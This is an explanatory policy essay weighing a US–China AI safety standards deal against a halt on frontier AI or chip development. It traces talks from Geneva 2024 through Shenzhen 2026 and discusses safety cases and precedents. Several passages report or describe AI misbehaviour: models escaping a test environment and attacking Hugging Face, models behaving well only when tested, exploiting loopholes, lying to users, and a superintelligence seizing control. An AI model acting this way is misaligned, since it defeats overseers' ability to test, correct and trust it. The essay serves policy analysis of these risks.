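# A US–China agreement on AI safety standards or a shared halt on AI and chip development: which is more feasible

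## What each kind of agreement would require, and what the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. The abilities that make these models valuable also create risks. Criminals could use them to attack power grids or design biological weapons, armed forces could let them make decisions that people should make, and the models could act in ways that nobody intended and that are hard to stop. A model built in one country can cause harm in the other, so the two governments have a reason to cooperate even as they compete.

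The US and China could make either of two kinds of agreement. They could agree on safety standards and let developers carry on, with independent reviewers checking that each new system is safe enough. Or they could halt the development of frontier AI, the production of the chips it runs on, or both. Which is more feasible depends a good deal on what each would require of a government, and on how much the two governments have already agreed on.

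### Safety cases and a standards agreement

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms long before anyone wrote one for an AI model. A safety case starts from a claim about what will not go wrong and an operating context, which specifies who will use the system, how they will access it, and which safeguards will be on. The argument connects evidence from tests, records and analysis to the claim.

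In an invented example, a company wants to offer a new model to the public through its website. It claims that the release will not give someone without scientific training any serious help in making a biological weapon. The operating context is that users can reach the model only through the company's servers, where a filter screens every request. The argument is that the model contains some dangerous information, but the filter blocks almost every attempt to extract it, and staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. For evidence, the company paid forty specialists to try to get past the filter for a month, and recorded how often they succeeded and how soon staff noticed.

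A flaw in any of these parts can undermine the safety case. The specialists may have lacked skill, or they may have tried only in English. The company might also later publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which would let anyone copy the model and run it without the filter. The safety case would then no longer hold, even though the model had not changed. A safety case covers a system in a particular use, so a developer that publishes its weights would need a different safety case from one that keeps the same model's weights private.

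A standards agreement is a deal under which both countries keep developing AI but hold developers to common or matching safety requirements. With common requirements, both countries apply one text. With matching ones, each writes its own rules and accepts the other's as good enough. Either way, negotiators would have to settle at least five things:

- which models need a safety case
- which dangers it must cover
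- how much risk is tolerable
- who carries out the independent review (assessment of the safety case by people who do not answer to the developer that wrote it)
- what happens to a model that fails

Swapping notes on how to test models is useful groundwork for all this, but it leaves every item on the list open.

### An AI halt and a chip halt

An AI halt is a deal under which both countries stop making frontier AI more capable, for a fixed time or until set conditions are met. Models already in use can stay in use. The difficult part of drafting one is defining what it prohibits. One option is a ceiling on the size of a training run, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). A ceiling is easy to write down, but developers also find better methods that get more out of the same amount of computing, so an agreement that froze capability would have to limit research too.

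A chip halt is a deal to stop making advanced AI chips, or to stop improving them. A chip cap is a milder deal that limits the number made. Both affect compute, the processing capacity that specialised chips in data centres provide for training and running AI. Existing chips would keep working, so a chip halt alone would not prevent anyone from training a stronger model next month. It would slow the growth of compute, and with it the growth in what developers can attempt.

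The entries below follow from these definitions, not from any draft that the two governments have published.

| Agreement | What a government must do | What it must stop | What it must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agreement | Adopt requirements that match the other country's; make developers write safety cases; give independent reviewers access and authority | The release or use of frontier models whose safety case fails review | Testing methods, and enough of the safety cases or review findings for the other side to trust them |
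| AI halt | Fix a line that no developer may cross, state or private; set an end date or the conditions for ending | Training and research that make frontier AI more capable | Where the large data centres are and what kind of work they do, military and intelligence sites included |
| Chip halt or chip cap | Order chip designers and manufacturers to stop, to freeze their designs or to keep to a number | Production of advanced AI chips, of improved ones, or of any above the cap | Factory output, purchases of chip-making equipment, and probably existing stocks |

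A government could join a standards agreement in stages, sharing test methods one year and admitting reviewers some years later. It is harder to see how a government could join a halt partially, though a short halt with a fixed end date, or a high cap on chips, would come closest.

### From Geneva to Lima, and then a gap

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side issued only its own short official summary. The talks produced no joint statement, shared project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The American side called the talks "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

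The makeup of the two delegations suggests that the governments wanted different things from the meeting. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with the technical ministries in support. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, which included officials who work on AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs takes this to mean that Beijing valued the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once valued climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

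Six months later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, the White House announced that the two sides had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is a written commitment by the two leaders, but it covers only that decision and includes no way to verify compliance. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has proposed expanding it into detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling risk. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of Chinese opinion, he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

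Then the official talks stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the centre where Sun works, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. According to Geopolitechs, Washington was lukewarm about reviving the safety talks after Donald Trump returned to office, and the two governments' dealings over AI mostly concerned chips and compute.

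### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers topics including 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but does not mention AI.

The Chinese account came four days after the visit ended. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), posted on the Chinese government's website, reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a daily briefing, in reply to a journalist, that the two leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. The written basis for the May agreement is therefore his reply, with no agenda, date or list of participants.

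Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models. He also ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements, although the fact sheet does not mention them. Trump was less optimistic when Fox News asked him about guardrails. He said that he and Xi had discussed them and that something "could be" agreed, but that competition made it hard.

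Bessent also suggested that talks might begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. In late July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials had still not set dates for the talks, which would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

### The September summit

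Earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, met informally with China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill. Both countries also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* cites as a sign of some common ground.

The official talks followed in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit, as part of wider trade negotiations. A Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges in those negotiations as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

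Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day the administration published a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council, its central government, published its own version the next day. Here at last both governments had put an agreement on AI in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages together, and they match almost sentence for sentence. (The Trump administration's official name for AI in general is "super intelligence", or SI. Elsewhere, superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.)

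| Point | White House fact sheet | State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

Wording this close suggests that officials settled it together and then each changed the labels. The labels did matter to Trump, who wanted Xi to adopt his term, and according to the fact sheet both leaders agreed to use it. But Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", which stops short of adopting the term. The dates differ slightly, and the Chinese version is stricter, since a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American one. Both versions refer to the "next"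 exchange, so the New York talks seem to count as the first. If so, the two sides had already held one round of the dialogue before either government announced it.

The channel is the most concrete thing in the two texts, but it is almost undefined. Stan points out that the fact sheet doesn't explain what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. These gaps affect whether either country would use the channel. In May, Xiao had warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A telephone line helps prevent that only if the country whose system has malfunctioned reports the problem, and it has an obvious motive to wait until it knows more, or to keep quiet. A duty to report within a set number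 of hours would change this, but neither text contains one.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese release lists the memorandum separately from the AI dialogue and does not link it to military AI.

The leaders' public statements differed. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi, speaking at the White House, said both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to the Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Kratsios added that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major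 breakthrough in the summit as a whole, though the analysts it consulted thought the working groups could keep later disputes from escalating.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the leaders met again, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Several outlets reported his prepared remarks, including The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Much of what he said about AI repeated points from September: a dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and a direct channel for serious incidents.

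Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which went further than the exchange of views on risks and benefits promised in the September texts. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes these words. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries the same passage, so the quotation does not rest only on Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Safety cases draw on testing before release, and this is the closest a senior official of either government has publicly come to discussing what a standards agreement would cover.

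It is still a statement by one government about what it expected to happen. An exchange of best practices also would not require either country to adopt them. American and Chinese officials could explain to each other how they test a model for help with cyberattacks, and then change nothing. But the exchange would probably show each side what the other tests for and what it ignores, which negotiators would need to know before they could write a common requirement.

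### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the APEC summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had reached an understanding on military AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

The only written record is Chinese, and it is vaguer than Bessent's account. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout is just as general and contains no specific limit on military systems. China has not publicly committed itself to what Bessent described.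 Bessent may still have reported the meeting accurately, since Xi may well have agreed with Trump there and preferred not to publish it.

It is also unclear what the two leaders agreed, because Bessent described it in several ways in one interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), citing Reuters, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first rule is much broader. A ship's defences that fire on an incoming missile without waiting for an officer would break it, but probably not the second. Even the second rule is ambiguous, since involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole campaign once or that someone confirms each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed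 to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

The 2026 Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, because it would also cover conventional war. It is weaker in form because its source is one participant's account, whereas the White House published the Lima statement.

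Trump's own remarks after the trip went beyond the military. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, writes that he announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. Taken at face value, these remarks describe the start of a standards agreement. But no text followed, and Trump added the condition that regulation must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He had also told Fox News in May that he wanted some guardrails, so the remarks may mean less than they appear to.

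It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. When the September fact sheet came out, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the promised "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the governments kept to their timetable, and the meeting produced the unwritten military understanding. If it meant a separate session of officials, there was no public sign of one by early December, such as an agenda, a list of participants or a readout, though officials may have met without saying so. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working or that the exchange on testing has taken place.

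Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Reuters expects tariffs to be the main unfinished business there.

### The record against the table

Very little of what the two governments have agreed meets the obligations in the first table. They have set up a dialogue and agreed on a channel for incidents, and one of them expects to compare testing methods. These steps belong in the column for what a government must reveal, but they require little disclosure because each side still chooses what to tell the other. No text that either government has published so far contains a common safety requirement, a reviewer with access to the other country's developers, or a limit on training, research or chip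 production. The US Commerce Department tightened chip export controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but that is a restriction by one country on the other rather than a limit that both accept.

A dialogue and an emergency line would be just as necessary under an AI halt as under a standards agreement. During a halt, each side would want a quick answer about a suspicious data centre. Only the exchange on testing belongs particularly to a standards agreement. It also fits what Xiao recommended before the Beijing summit, when she called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents. American officials' accounts later included both. She also proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks and talks on shared terminology, but neither appears in the published texts.

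Staffing may be part of what keeps the two governments from going further. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that endorsement by the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. A standards agreement would need such agencies from its first day to read the safety cases, and an AI halt would need them to decide which models and training runs it covers.

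## The case for agreeing on safety standards first

People who want standards before limits accept that the two governments have agreed on very little, but they argue that the first steps need hardly any agreement. Testing its own models for dangerous abilities makes a country safer whatever its rival does, so neither government has to wait for the other. A halt is harder to begin, because a country that stops alone may fall behind.

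### "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan (2026) named this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. Under this approach, each government reduces the risks from its own developers' models because its own security requires it, so the most important decisions are made within each country.

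China already has rules and standards to build on. Its regulators make companies register and test models, using technical standards that experts from industry, universities and government write together. In Sheehan's view, this has not dramatically slowed innovation. But the binding rules lag behind the newest concerns. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that a recent Chinese framework names models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. It also recommends that developers validate safety during training, but it is only guidance.

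The United States has deeper research on frontier safety than China but patchier rules. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for American Progress, the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for American frontier models but keeps its terms secret. Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028.

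Sheehan wants the two sides to warn each other about emerging threats and share methods of detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading a human operator. American officials could also learn how China runs a registration system, without copying its censorship. Governments would handle the sensitive topics, and the rest could go through Track II dialogues, unofficial meetings of scholars and former officials.

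Some of this knowledge would help a rival build better models. As a rule of thumb for what to share, Sheehan suggests that if a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. The principle seems right, but nobody can measure safety that precisely, and it is hard to apply when the two effects are similar in size. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents but also makes the model more useful to an army.

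Little of this depends on trust in the other side's intentions. Sheehan distinguishes that trust from confidence in the other side's understanding, which he thinks conversation can supply. Suppose Chinese officials tell the Americans that they test for models that evade human control. The Americans can ask how the testers would notice a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. People who have worked on the problem will have at least a partial answer, while people who have only read a briefing note probably won't. The Americans learn only a limited amount this way, since a well-informed delegation may have little influence over the companies at home. Sheehan accepts that understanding doesn't guarantee action, but he thinks it's better than each side knowing nothing and assuming that the other is racing ahead recklessly.

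He would also keep bargaining out of the talks. If China offered more safety work in return for looser export controls, he would expect that work to be half-hearted, and he thinks the Americans should walk away if such a trade is all China wants.

### What would be on the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, apply Sheehan's idea to the official dialogue. Writing for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, they propose that specialists from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. Their first list of risks is short:

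- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- unreliability, such as defective code or a bad recommendation that damages critical infrastructure

They would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models from the negotiations. They would also not press China to stop publishing its models' weights, because Chinese developers publish almost all of theirs and Beijing would see such pressure as an indirect way of holding them back. Their model for any understanding is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither leader made his own restraint depend on the other's. Officials negotiated only the timing and setting of that announcement.

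In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview by Ryan Hass of Brookings, his colleague Kyle Chan proposes three measures. The first is a common set of non-binding guidelines for releasing frontier models, including guardrails against assisting cyber, chemical or biological attacks. The second is sharing limited information about attempted misuse, such as sample prompts and the kinds of people behind them. The third, an emergency hotline, resembles the incident channel that the two governments announced in September.

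Chan wants common guidelines because of what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the country whose models refuse the least. Under the parallel approach this would remain possible, since two countries can exchange methods for years and still set different minimum standards. MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless say that the dialogue should not aim even for shared norms. Chan's guidelines have a gap too, because a rule about what a model must refuse does little once the developer has published the weights. To close that gap, the guidelines would have to cover the decision to publish, a subject MacCarthy and Schonander want the US not to press.

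Chinese state media has published arguments for common standards. Castro (2025) made a modest case in the China Daily article *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, arguing that joint testing and incident reporting need no shared laws. Six months later, the newspaper published *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), which quotes Fred Teng, the president of a US–China policy institute, calling on both governments to align their standards for advanced models. Another expert in the article, the political scientist Zhiqun Zhu, warns that agreeing on where and how AI can be used would be "a tall order". Beijing evidently doesn't mind readers seeing the proposal, but that doesn't mean the government will adopt it.

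The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, wants the dialogue to prepare for stricter measures. It was responding to a letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who asked the US government to support ways of pacing automated AI research (AI systems doing the work of improving AI). IFP recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to draft and harmonise guidelines for managing the risks of this research. They would also start to discuss which verification technologies they might use, and whether to audit each other or bring in a third party. Meanwhile, the US would develop those technologies at home through a consortium of companies and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One project would be a data centre built so that outsiders could verify what happens inside.

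IFP suggests that domestic policy include thresholds beyond which automated research becomes too dangerous to continue as before. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and compute into safety research or new applications. If joint US–China guidelines contained similar thresholds, the two governments would already have a draft of one of the hardest clauses in an agreement to halt AI development.

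IFP cites the precedent of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from both countries signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They are a precedent for companies more than for governments. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed them, but China did not join the governments' statement at the same summit.

The first chance to try any of these agendas may have come in late November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next dialogue.

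### How much the two countries' documents have in common

Negotiators would already have some work to build on. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Bilingual researchers read the originals line by line and labelled each relevant passage by risk, by proposed way of governing AI, or by both. They labelled 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese. Two of the researchers then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

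"Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed. "Moderate" meant some agreement with clear differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
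| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and compute; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlap is mostly on subjects that a standards agreement for frontier AI could omit. The agreement would have to cover dangerous capabilities, evaluations and external audits, but these are all in the middle row, where the differences are large. In the American documents, an outside audit is desirable in itself, while in the Chinese ones it is an option for a company that lacks the staff to do its own. Overlap is weak on risk assessment and disclosure, the subjects closest to what a safety case involves.

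Even strong overlap would not show that either government is willing to be bound. The researchers chose documents that address a domestic audience, and a government can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes. The American half of the comparison, for example, relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and also caution that documents may not capture how officials apply the rules. Sixteen of the 44 documents came from companies, which cannot commit a government. Overlap would show at most that officials on both sides would recognise many of the same problems. This is probably more true now than in 2024, given the dangers that the recent Chinese framework names.

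### A worked example: testing for help with biological weapons

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, and Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing centre where Xiao Qian works, calls biological misuse a logical starting point for cooperation. The two governments could agree to test every frontier model for this risk before release.

The United States and China would first have to agree on what to test for. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a leading Chinese safety benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order focused on how much a model adds to what someone could already do with the internet. These approaches can give opposite results for the same model. A model that repeats a fact about a toxin from a school textbook fails the content test, even though it gives nobody a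 new ability. A model that helps an amateur fix a failing laboratory procedure, without mentioning a weapon, could pass the content test while doing far more to help an attacker. A shared test would need to measure this added help, and Chinese evaluators might have to build much of that test from scratch.

Next, the two sides would have to decide what to put in writing.

| Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|
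| The type of person the test imagines, for example someone with a biology degree and no laboratory of their own | The questions and the correct answers |
| The conditions: safeguards on or off, number of attempts, time allowed | Transcripts of what the models wrote |
| How the evaluators choose and train the people who mark the answers | Prompts that got past a model's safeguards |
| The level of help at which a model fails | The particular steps on which a model helped most |

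The right-hand column is secret because a good test is dangerous. To write one, specialists have to work out which steps defeat most amateurs and then ask about those. An attacker could therefore learn from the questions which steps to concentrate on, and from the answers how to carry them out. A developer could also train a model on the questions and answers, making it better at what the test is meant to detect. This is the "fine line" Sheehan describes between testing for a capability and building it. Detailed results that name models are also risky, because an attacker could use them to choose which one to download.

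To get around this, each country could write its own secret questions to a common specification. Both could then run the same set of harmless questions, such as ones about ordinary laboratory work, to check that their graders give similar scores. However, neither side could tell whether the other's secret questions were hard enough. If direct technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead, which is safer but tells each side less.

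So a shared biological test is feasible in a limited form. The countries could agree on the method and on what counts as failing, but each would have to trust the other's results largely without verification.

### Two agreements without intrusive inspection

By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* hit Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and stay well clear of the other side's ships. It also banned them from practising attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at those ships, and required each navy to give warning of exercises that might endanger shipping. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, forbid shadowing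 or provide for inspections. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement fairly well. Serious incidents became rarer, and the two navies continued to review them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts had broken down. There were still violations, as in 1984, when the Soviet carrier *Minsk* fired flares at an American frigate.

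The US and Chinese militaries also have rules of this type for encounters at sea and in the air. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), officers reviewed how the rules had been implemented over a year in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The second precedent is closer to AI but less encouraging. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The pledge did not cover spying for military or political purposes. Obama's administration had been preparing sanctions, which gave Xi a reason to agree.

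Nine months later the security company FireEye reported that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer foreign networks. But the decline had begun in 2014, before the pledge, around the time American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking. China was also reorganising its armed forces, and some of the hackers may have become harder to detect. In late 2018 US officials accused China of breaking the pledge, and prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to its security ministry. China denied the accusations. At best, the pledge helped reduce the theft for two or three years.

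The two cases differ in several ways, including how easily a violation is detected. When a warship comes too close, the captain of the other ship can report it. A company may take months to discover that someone has stolen its designs, and longer to show who did it. Skipped or weak safety tests would be at least as hard to detect from abroad. The motives, however, are closer to those of the two navies. Neither government wants its own developers to release a model that helps terrorists, just as neither navy wanted a collision. Standards against misuse are therefore the most likely to last without inspection. If a standard began to make a country fall behind in the race, the 2015 pledge would be the better guide to whether it would last.

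### If nobody checks, what do standards achieve?

The main objection is that a safety standard doesn't constrain developers if nobody checks whether they comply. A careful developer would have tested its model anyway, and a careless one can falsely claim that it did.

Recent events partly support the objection. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Trump administration then reportedly suggested asking American and Chinese developers to police themselves, which the Center for American Progress called insufficient. Vague standards are also inadequate for military use. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless leaders define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

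Supporters of standards reply that stricter deals need institutions that do not yet exist, and that governments build them through modest cooperation. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* proposes a working group that begins with easy exchanges of information and "ratchets up" to real technical and political cooperation. A standards dialogue could help build the expert agencies and the emergency line that an AI halt would also need, and both would be useful even if no halt followed. The Center for American Progress also wants both countries to publish their latest research on keeping AI systems under human control, a step that requires no reciprocity. American developers might gain from publishing even if Chinese developers did not, since a Chinese model that escaped control would also endanger Americans.

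This is a good reply to the claim that standards are useless, but it doesn't show that standards lead to stricter agreements. Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on long-range missiles the day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement, so they didn't need the modest deal to build up to the strict one. The 2024 Geneva talks didn't lead quickly to more, either. Building on standards also takes time, and if automated research makes models improve much faster, institutions that grow by one or two meetings a year will be too slow. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, in which case the two countries would have to "adapt quickly".

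Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, thinks something other than familiarity will have to change China's mind. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants the dialogue to aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. They object that this would turn an exchange between specialists into an arms-control negotiation. They think red lines and limits on release should wait until the two sides have rebuilt some trust, and that nobody should use safety talks to hold back Chinese models.

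McGuire's own article, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, is more pessimistic than their summary suggests. He says an effective agreement is unattainable for now because China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He also thinks nobody could verify one. He would first tighten export controls to stretch the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. If China were far behind and worried by American models, it might accept limits on itself in return for modest limits on the US, and keep to them for fear of getting caught. Until then, he wants a narrow safety dialogue that excludes export controls, which is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander want. IFP also combines joint guidelines with tighter controls.

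The main disagreement is about what would bring Beijing to accept limits later. Pressure does not seem to rule out modest talks, since Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. It is much less clear whether pressure would produce a stricter deal. McGuire points out that the US and the Soviet Union reached their first nuclear agreements only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but this is evidence that a shared fright, rather than an American lead, brings agreement. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the US by the time it accepted limits on its long-range missiles in 1972.

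## The case for a verified halt

Sheehan acknowledges that parallel safety work may not be enough, and people who favour a halt are fairly sure it won't be. They can accept that standards would make today's models safer, but they worry about superintelligence. They think nobody can yet write a sound safety case for it, and they expect two countries in a race to approve unsound ones.

### What a safety case for superintelligence would have to show

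The company in the invented example could test its filter before release, and withdraw the model if the filter later failed. For a superintelligence, the central claim would be that the system will not or cannot take control from people. If that claim turned out to be false, the developer could not learn from the failure, because it might be permanent. Most of the evidence would have to come from weaker models, which lack the abilities that make the claim doubtful.

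In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) see evidence in current models that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it is safe. A model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions of numbers set by automated training, rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Users can still talk models past their safeguards, and some models exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Alignment may still be solved, so Scher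 and colleagues propose a halt that ends when the research is good enough.

Under a standards agreement, reviewers would normally assess a model after training and before release. Scher and colleagues think this is too late for the most dangerous models. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a developer might discover the danger only once the weights existed and someone could steal them. Governments would then have to control who runs the model as well as who trains new ones, which would take more intrusive checks. Negotiators could demand a safety case before training begins, but engineers would have to write it about a system nobody had yet observed.

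Competition makes weak safety cases easier to accept. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An American reviewer who asked for another year of evidence would be asking the US to give up its whole lead, and a Chinese reviewer who did the same would be giving up a chance to close the gap. A reviewer with clear proof of danger would probably still refuse approval. But the evidence about a superintelligence is likely to be ambiguous, which is when pressure from a company or a ministry has the most effect. During a halt, reviewers wouldn't face this pressure because there would be no new frontier model to approve.

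Supporters of a halt do not have to show that disaster is likely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave lower odds, and all these figures are guesses. But governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants over risks hundreds of times less likely than 10 per cent, so by that standard even a 1 per cent chance should be alarming.

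In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement. Its press release, Hardin's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists AI scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and actors among the signatories. The statement does not specify who would inspect whom or exactly what developers would have to stop doing.

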